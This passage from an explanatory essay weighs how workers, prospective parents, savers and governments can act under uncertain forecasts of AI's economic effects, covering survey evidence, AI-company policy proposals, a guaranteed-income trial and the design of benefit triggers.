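| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 points |
| Advisers' own chance of changing occupation | 11% | +1.4 points |

Employers who learned that machines could do a clerk's whole job planned to train their clerks, serve more clients and keep most of the extra profit. Some explained that tax advice is a "people's business" because clients want somebody to talk to. Some clients still arrive with a year's receipts in a shoebox. German law also fixes many fees and requires a licensed adviser for some filings, so clients can't easily switch to cheaper software.

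This is reassuring for a tax clerk considering leaving within the next year or two, but less so for one planning the next twenty years. Germany had more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so employers had little reason to dismiss anyone. The experiment also changed beliefs about what machines could do at the time. It didn't convince anyone that AGI was coming, so it can't show how employers would act if they believed that.

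Brüll and colleagues also checked whether the firms advertised jobs between April and August 2025, and found no effect. They conclude that this rules out even moderate changes, which seems too strong. Only 1.3 percent of firms would normally have advertised in that period, and the margin of error allows for anything from a 15 percent fall to a 38 percent rise in that share.

A worker can also change how they do a job without leaving it. Bracha and colleagues found that the most worried workers were those who felt neutral about whether AI had made them more productive. An estimated 21 percent of them feared losing their jobs, compared with about 6 percent of both those who strongly agreed that it had helped and those who strongly disagreed. The researchers think the neutral group uses AI for some tasks without gaining much from it. That doesn't prove that learning to use AI better would protect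 them, since the workers who gain most may have had safer jobs to begin with. But someone who can't tell which occupations will last should usually try that first, because it takes a few evenings rather than the years needed to retrain as a nurse.

Whether an expensive career change is worthwhile depends as much on how long the new career lasts as on how long the old one would have. Suppose a translator correctly predicts that AI will take over translation and spends three years and most of their savings becoming a lawyer, but AI transforms legal work in the fifth year. The translator is worse off than if they had kept the savings and continued translating for as long as the work lasted.

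### Having children

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home from dropping her children at elementary school when she read AI insiders' warnings about human extinction and stopped in the street. Some people who expect AGI soon write online that they feel torn about whether to have children.

No good survey shows how many people have acted on that feeling. A 2025 United Nations study of 14,000 adults, summarised in Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026), found that one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted, because of costs, insecure work and fear of the future. AI could add to all three, but the summary doesn't single it out.

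Other research gives some reason to doubt that AI is a major cause of people not having children. In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, Cohen (2026) re-examined the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of adults without children and found that most of the reasons were personal, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more, and that the environment was not the main one. Fears about AI may likewise be more prominent in the news than in people's decisions. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults for *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*. Childless people aged 25 to 34 who had never married expected a good relationship, a good career, plenty of money and owning a home to each add much more to their satisfaction with life than children would.

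AI could still affect these choices indirectly if it makes careers less secure and homes harder to buy. Young adults in Kearney's survey ranked a career and owning a home above having children, and many people want both in place first.

For someone who wants children, job displacement, unlike extinction, is mainly a money problem. Most of the cost of raising a child falls over the next twenty years, when the parents' pay may be at risk, so it makes sense for them to build savings and avoid a mortgage that needs two full salaries. These steps also help with ordinary unemployment.

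The risk of extinction raises the question of whether it is right to have a child who may die early, which no break-even calculation can settle. In 1900 roughly one in five American children died before the age of five, and most parents presumably thought their children's lives were worth starting, though they had far less choice about having children than people do now. Expecting a child to have many good years even in the bad case is a reason to go ahead, though a parent who would feel constant dread on the child's behalf has a reason not to.

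Waiting for forecasters to agree is impractical for people deciding whether to have children. The expert panel's dates for AGI are spread over decades, much longer than most people can put off having children. A couple in their twenties can wait three years for better evidence and lose little, but a couple around forty who wait that long may unintentionally give up their chance to have children.

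### Which choices people can undo

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he wasn't putting money into his 401(k), because he saw a substantial chance of catastrophe in the longer term and wanted to be able to reach his money. This is a much safer choice than Soares's because Hendrycks can still save and can change his mind next year, although he gives up some tax relief and perhaps an employer's contribution. Other Americans can often avoid even that trade-off by using, for instance, a Roth individual retirement account, which lets savers withdraw their contributions at any time without tax or penalty.

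Similar beliefs can lead to choices that are easy to reverse or very hard to reverse:

| Easier to undo | Harder to undo | What the person loses if AI changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping savings where they are easy to reach | Spending them | Some tax relief, or all the money |
| Taking a year's leave from university | Leaving for good | A year's delay, or the higher pay |
| Learning to use AI in a current job | Retraining for a new profession | A few evenings, or years of income |
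| Waiting to have children at 27 | Waiting at 40 | A short delay, or perhaps the chance |

Clymer's gap year began as a reversible choice. A student who is unsure can also take a gap year to work in the field, then decide with better information about both AI and the job.

Spending savings early is harder to justify than it looks. Sharon Korinek said that her family, who had always budgeted carefully, were taking an extra, very expensive holiday. That makes sense if AI is likely to prevent them from taking one later. If AI brings abundance, the same trip should become cheaper, so optimists like Musk have the least reason to hurry. If AI brings unemployment, the family will wish they had saved the money.

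The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* suggested that people's reactions to Musk's advice would depend on how close they were to retirement. The cost of following the advice also depends on this. Suppose two people each plan to save $5,000 a year until they are 65, and earn 5 percent a year after inflation. The first stops at 25, sees no sign of abundance by 30, and starts again, saving about $6,700 a year to catch up. The second stops at 55, starts again at 60, and must save about $11,400 a year. Young people can therefore treat a pause as an experiment, provided they do start again. The older saver also has less reason to pause, because there is less time for AI to make the savings unnecessary.

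People who follow these forecasts also differ in how well they could absorb the loss if the forecasts proved wrong. Musk will never need a pension. Anton Korinek is a professor whose subject becomes more important as AI advances, and Clymer had a job in the field he wanted to work in. According to Marketplace, all the believers it interviewed accepted that they might be wrong, and most would probably recover if they were.

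Many people who hear the same advice have no such protection. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55 percent of American adults had enough set aside to cover three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021. Fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from their savings. Households without that cushion would benefit from an emergency fund whether they face AI, illness or a broken boiler, and building one should come before any bet on AI shares or abundance. A better forecast won't help some households because they can't afford to save enough for an emergency fund.

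## Public policy under disagreement about the future

Households that can't save enough to protect themselves depend on their governments, whose forecasts are no better than anyone else's. Some voters expect machines to take most jobs within ten years, and others expect AI to change work about as much as the personal computer did. A government can act without deciding who is right, because some policies are worth having in either case.

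Economic policy matters most in the futures that Amadori and colleagues call "replacement", in which machines do much or nearly all of the work and people remain as owners and consumers. Measures such as better unemployment insurance would not help in a future where AI kills everyone.

### Sorting the proposals

A policy that would be worthwhile even if AI changed little doesn't need a forecast to justify it. If a policy would be worthwhile only in a transformed economy, a government can postpone it if it takes weeks to set up, but not if it takes twenty years.

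| Proposal | Group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | Makes sense either way | Recessions happen with or without AI |
| Short retraining courses for existing vacancies | Makes sense either way | They pay off quickly, as long as there are jobs |
| Benefits that start when an indicator crosses a threshold | Makes sense either way | They cost little until people need them |
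| Public wealth fund holding AI shares | Makes sense only if the strong predictions are true | It pays little unless AI profits soar, and takes years to build up |
| Basic income large enough to live on | Can wait | It is very expensive now and quick to start |
| Taxes on computing | Can wait | Governments can add them if revenue from wages falls |

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance because nobody knows how many workers AI will displace or which ones, and all fifty states already run it. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* adds that help should go to all unemployed workers, not only those who can prove AI took their jobs. Such proof would often be impossible. A firm may close because a rival used AI better, and a graduate may never learn why nobody hired her.

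Retraining is less dependable. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites mixed evidence on traditional government courses but significant income gains from shorter programmes that prepare people for particular employers. Even the best course would be wasted if machines could do nearly every job.

The case for a basic income and a tax on computing also depends on the strong predictions, if their purpose is to replace wages and the taxes on wages. They can wait because a government could introduce them fairly quickly. In 2020 the first pandemic payments reached Americans within three weeks of the law that authorised them. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collects. The same payment would be much easier to afford in an economy several times as large. People who support a basic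 income as a cure for poverty have no reason to wait, because their case doesn't depend on AI.

The case for taxing computing is that governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so they lose revenue when income shifts from workers to owners. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages taxed at 30 percent and 40 going to owners taxed at 15 percent. The government collects 24. If wages fall to 40 and owners' income rises to 60, it collects only 21. But if growth also doubles both incomes, it collects 42 without a new tax. A government therefore needs the new tax most if AI displaces workers without producing much growth, and it can watch for that. Taxing computing now would discourage useful work, and economists were more opposed to the idea than in favour.

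### What the AI companies propose

AI companies have sorted policies by the level of economic disruption that would call for them, and have since changed the sorting. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* offered policy ideas for further study. Eastgate Software's summary, *Anthropic outlines policies to manage AI's economic impact*, lists taxes on computing or on tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a response to moderate disruption. By June 2026, Anthropic was considering such taxes only for the most extreme scenario.

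The June framework has three levels, with unemployment at about 5 percent, at about 10 percent, and above any past peak. The rate was 4.3 percent at the time, according to Fortune (2026), and has since fallen to 4.0 percent. At the first level, Anthropic would pay for training and offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. American evidence on wage insurance is encouraging, but results from Canada and Germany are less so. At the second level, Anthropic would extend unemployment benefits and support regulation to slow displacement. For the third, it names a basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as possibilities, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

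Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the change is permanent. A tax credit for firms that keep their workers, for instance, can help people through a bad year. If the jobs are never coming back, it ties people's incomes to employment just when a government may need to separate the two.

Anthropic is keenest to make an early start on capital accounts for every American. The government would open them before disruption is visible so that the money has time to grow. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in eighteen years but only about $1,280 in five. An account could give a newborn a useful start but would do very little for a forty-year-old translator, and Anthropic accepts that the accounts wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term.

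OpenAI published its own proposals in April 2026. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a national wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, and benefits that expand automatically once disruption passes "defined thresholds", which the summary doesn't specify. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

The paper also leaves open where the wealth fund's money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, recalls that Altman once suggested that large companies pay an annual levy, in shares, worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 5 percent of each company after two years, 22 percent after ten and 39 percent after twenty. A fund that starts when workers are already losing their jobs would therefore be too late to help them much.

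Suppose those companies are worth $50 trillion and pay out 3 percent of their value each year. A 22 percent stake would bring in $330 billion, or about $1,200 per adult. If AI made the companies ten times as valuable, each adult would receive about $12,000. The fund would pay well if AI companies grew enormously rich, but not if machines replaced workers and competition wiped out the profits. It would also tax other shareholders heavily, since they would receive 3 percent a year and give up 2.5 percent.

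Critics suspect these proposals are partly advertising. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague and notes that OpenAI's paper moves quickly from helping poor communities to building more power supply for AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that many readers questioned OpenAI's motives. By June, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A fund would also give every voter a financial interest in the profits of companies the government is supposed to regulate. None of this makes the proposals wrong, but a legislature should want the details worked out by someone other than the companies.

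### The OpenResearch cash trial

According to CBS News, Altman has said that a basic income could become necessary as technology eliminates "traditional jobs". He helped to fund the largest American trial of one. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that trial, which enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before it began. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020. The other 2,000 formed a comparison group and received $50 a month.

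The larger payments reduced recipients' own incomes, excluding the payments, by about $1,800 a year, according to the researchers' revised figures of September 2025. The share of recipients working or looking for work fell by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

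Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs. They felt better off in the first year, but that effect was gone by the second. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* emphasises that people in their twenties studied more. Vivalt and colleagues also see signs of this but treat them as only suggestive.

Other trials have given different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States* (2026) found that cash payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. However, only four of those trials gave money to at least 500 people, and chance can easily skew the results of small trials.

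Whichever figure is right, it measures how people respond to money when they can also work. The trial's results suggest that the availability of jobs affects this response. Recipients cut back on work more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, and Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people there may have felt surer of finding another job, though the two states differ in other ways too. In an economy with few jobs, hardly anyone would have work to give up. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues more generally that the worry about generous benefits discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce.

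The payments also supplemented other income. Households in the comparison group had an average income of about $48,000 during the study, so a household living only on the $12,000 would have a quarter as much. A thousand recipients spread over nineteen counties were too few to push up rents or wages, but a national programme might do both, and someone would have to pay for it. The trial is useful evidence about introducing a basic income today, but it can't show how people would live on one after most paid work had gone.

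### The case for acting early

Putting a policy in the "can wait" group assumes voters will still be able to get it later. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) doubt that they will. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse governments. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but one funded by oil has much less reason to.

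Drago and Laine expect that if AI can replace workers, firms everywhere would stop hiring. Governments would get their money from AI companies instead of from wages, so spending on schools and hospitals would no longer pay for itself. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't. People would depend on charity because they could no longer strike and governments wouldn't need their taxes. If this is right, people need to secure their share of the gains while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

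Norway is a counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen and its people are among the best off in the world, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This supports building institutions early, but it is also reassuring for countries that already have them.

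Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most do no paid work, yet Social Security is the largest American federal programme and politicians are afraid to cut it, because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine could reply that the government still needs the pensioners' children, who expect to draw the same pension one day. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly any voters work, so neither side can prove its point.

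A LessWrong reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to do every job could also make weapons, so it would be dangerous long before society settled into permanent unemployment. That is a good reason to work on safety as well, but people could still lose bargaining power gradually while machines are taking over jobs.

Drago and Laine would take a shift in government revenue towards the oil states' pattern as evidence that the curse had begun. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

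Securing a claim early doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget. A wealth fund set up for AI would need to protect its payments as well as its capital.

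Drago and Laine's main remedy is for developers to build tools that make people more productive, rather than redistribution. They want employers to need workers for longer, and more people to be able to acquire skills and property. In 2025 they noted that, on the trend at that time, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Progress since then has been nearly twice as fast as that trend, which would bring the date forward from about 2032 to 2028. The faster pace makes their warning more urgent, but it also makes their remedy harder to carry out in time.

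### The case for waiting

Nearly seven million Americans are looking for work now, and money that a government puts into a fund for the 2040s can't help them. Large programmes that start too early can also fail in ways that make them harder to revive. If a government borrowed $1 trillion to buy AI shares and they lost half their value, the loss would be about $1,850 per adult, and voters might not support a second attempt. A levy that companies pay in shares avoids that risk.

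In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means taking steps beforehand to limit the damage from whatever happens. They were writing mainly about accidents and misuse, and they objected to drastic policies that depend on one forecast. For example, a government that expects superintelligence might restrict advanced AI to a few developers. If the forecast is wrong, the government will have concentrated power without good reason. The same reasoning favours robust economic measures like those the American automation commission recommended in 1966.

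Resilience is a good guide to programmes that a government can expand when it needs to. It is a weaker answer to Drago and Laine, who worry that the government will no longer want to expand them. Their argument applies much more to ownership and legal rights than to monthly payments. A country could therefore create a small wealth fund now, with strong legal protection and a levy that rises if company profits take a much larger share of national income, and leave the basic income until later. If AI disappoints, the country will have little to regret because it will still have a modest public investment fund.

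### The post-growth view

Both sides of that argument assume there will be more to share. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) question whether more output would bring abundance. They belong to the *post-growth* school, which wants rich countries to aim for well-being, equality and a healthy environment instead of a larger GDP. They point out that billions of people still can't meet their essential needs, although humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", scientists' estimates of safe limits on environmental damage. On this view, abundance depends on who gets the output and how producing it affects the planet.

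O'Neill and colleagues don't expect better technology to solve the environmental problem, because people tend to respond to efficiency by producing more, which economists call the *rebound effect*. If AI halved the energy needed to make each product but tripled production, energy use would still rise by half. They want caps on resource use. They would add a wealth tax and a basic income if machines cause mass unemployment, partly so that people could afford what the machines make.

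The claim that growth and environmental damage go together is too strong for some kinds of damage. Britain has roughly halved its own greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy grew by more than two-thirds. Countries that have cut their total use of materials while growing are harder to find. Thirty percent annual growth would also be a far more severe test than any Britain has faced.

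People can support a resource cap without accepting the rest of the theory. A cap set somewhat above today's use would cost almost nothing if AI disappointed, because nobody would reach it, and it would start to limit use if growth exploded, without anyone having to forecast the explosion. The cap would then make energy expensive, so the government would also have to decide who received the money from selling permits. If data-centre owners got the permits free, poorer households would pay higher bills and receive nothing in return.

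### A trigger in detail

Governments can design benefits that expand only when jobs are disappearing quickly. Congress could, for example, pay displaced workers for longer than the 26 weeks that most states allow. Anthropic suggests using the unemployment rate as the main trigger and expanding benefits at about 10 percent. After the financial crisis, American unemployment did not reach 10 percent until October 2009, four months after the recession ended.

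A better indicator is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, averaged over three months to smooth out noise. Unlike the unemployment rate, it also reflects people who give up looking for work, and retirement hardly affects it. In this example, if the average falls one percentage point below its highest level of the past year, benefits last up to 26 weeks longer in every state, whatever caused the job losses.

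Suppose the share starts at 80 percent and falls by a quarter of a point each month, or about 325,000 people. The three-month average is one point lower by the fifth month, and the government publishes that figure early in the sixth. If states need three months to change their computer systems, the extra payments start in the ninth month. People who lost their jobs in the first month run out of ordinary benefits in the seventh, so they spend about two months without benefits.

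| Fall that triggers the benefits | Figure published | Payments start if states need one month | Payments start if states need three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 7 |
| 1 point | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 9 |
| 2 points | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 13 |

Lowering the threshold from one point to half a point saves two months, and so does cutting the states' delay from three months to one. Faster systems are the better choice because, unlike a lower threshold, they don't cause more false alarms. They would also help in an ordinary recession. Anthropic notes that many states still use old systems that struggled during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions.

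Triggers can give false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule that signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. It gave the signal in July 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs was the highest in more than twenty years, so the trigger in this example would have stayed off.

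A trigger should require more evidence when a false alarm would cost more. If a false alarm gave a million people six more months of unemployment benefits at $2,000 a month, it would cost $12 billion, and the money would still go to people without jobs. Six months of a $1,000 monthly basic income for every adult would cost $1.6 trillion. Congress should therefore require much more evidence before starting the basic income, such as two years of falling employment and growing output. That pattern would suggest automation, because output usually falls in a recession. The test could still mislead, since American employers kept cutting jobs for 21 months after the 2001 recession ended, while output grew. The extended unemployment benefits would support people during the two-year wait if Congress let them last that long.

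The rule for ending the benefits needs as much care. If the law always compares employment with the past year, a permanent fall eventually stops counting, and the benefits end while people are still out of work. Something similar happened in 2012, when many states lost federal extended benefits because their unemployment rates, though still high, were no longer rising. To prevent this, the law could keep comparing employment with its level before the benefits were triggered.

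This trigger would still miss the people AI may be hurting first. It doesn't count anyone under 25, and unemployment insurance generally excludes people who have never had a job. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to new workers who can't find a job, but only once unemployment is near 10 percent. A separate trigger for recent graduates could help them sooner, but it would give more false alarms because employment figures for small groups fluctuate more from month to month.
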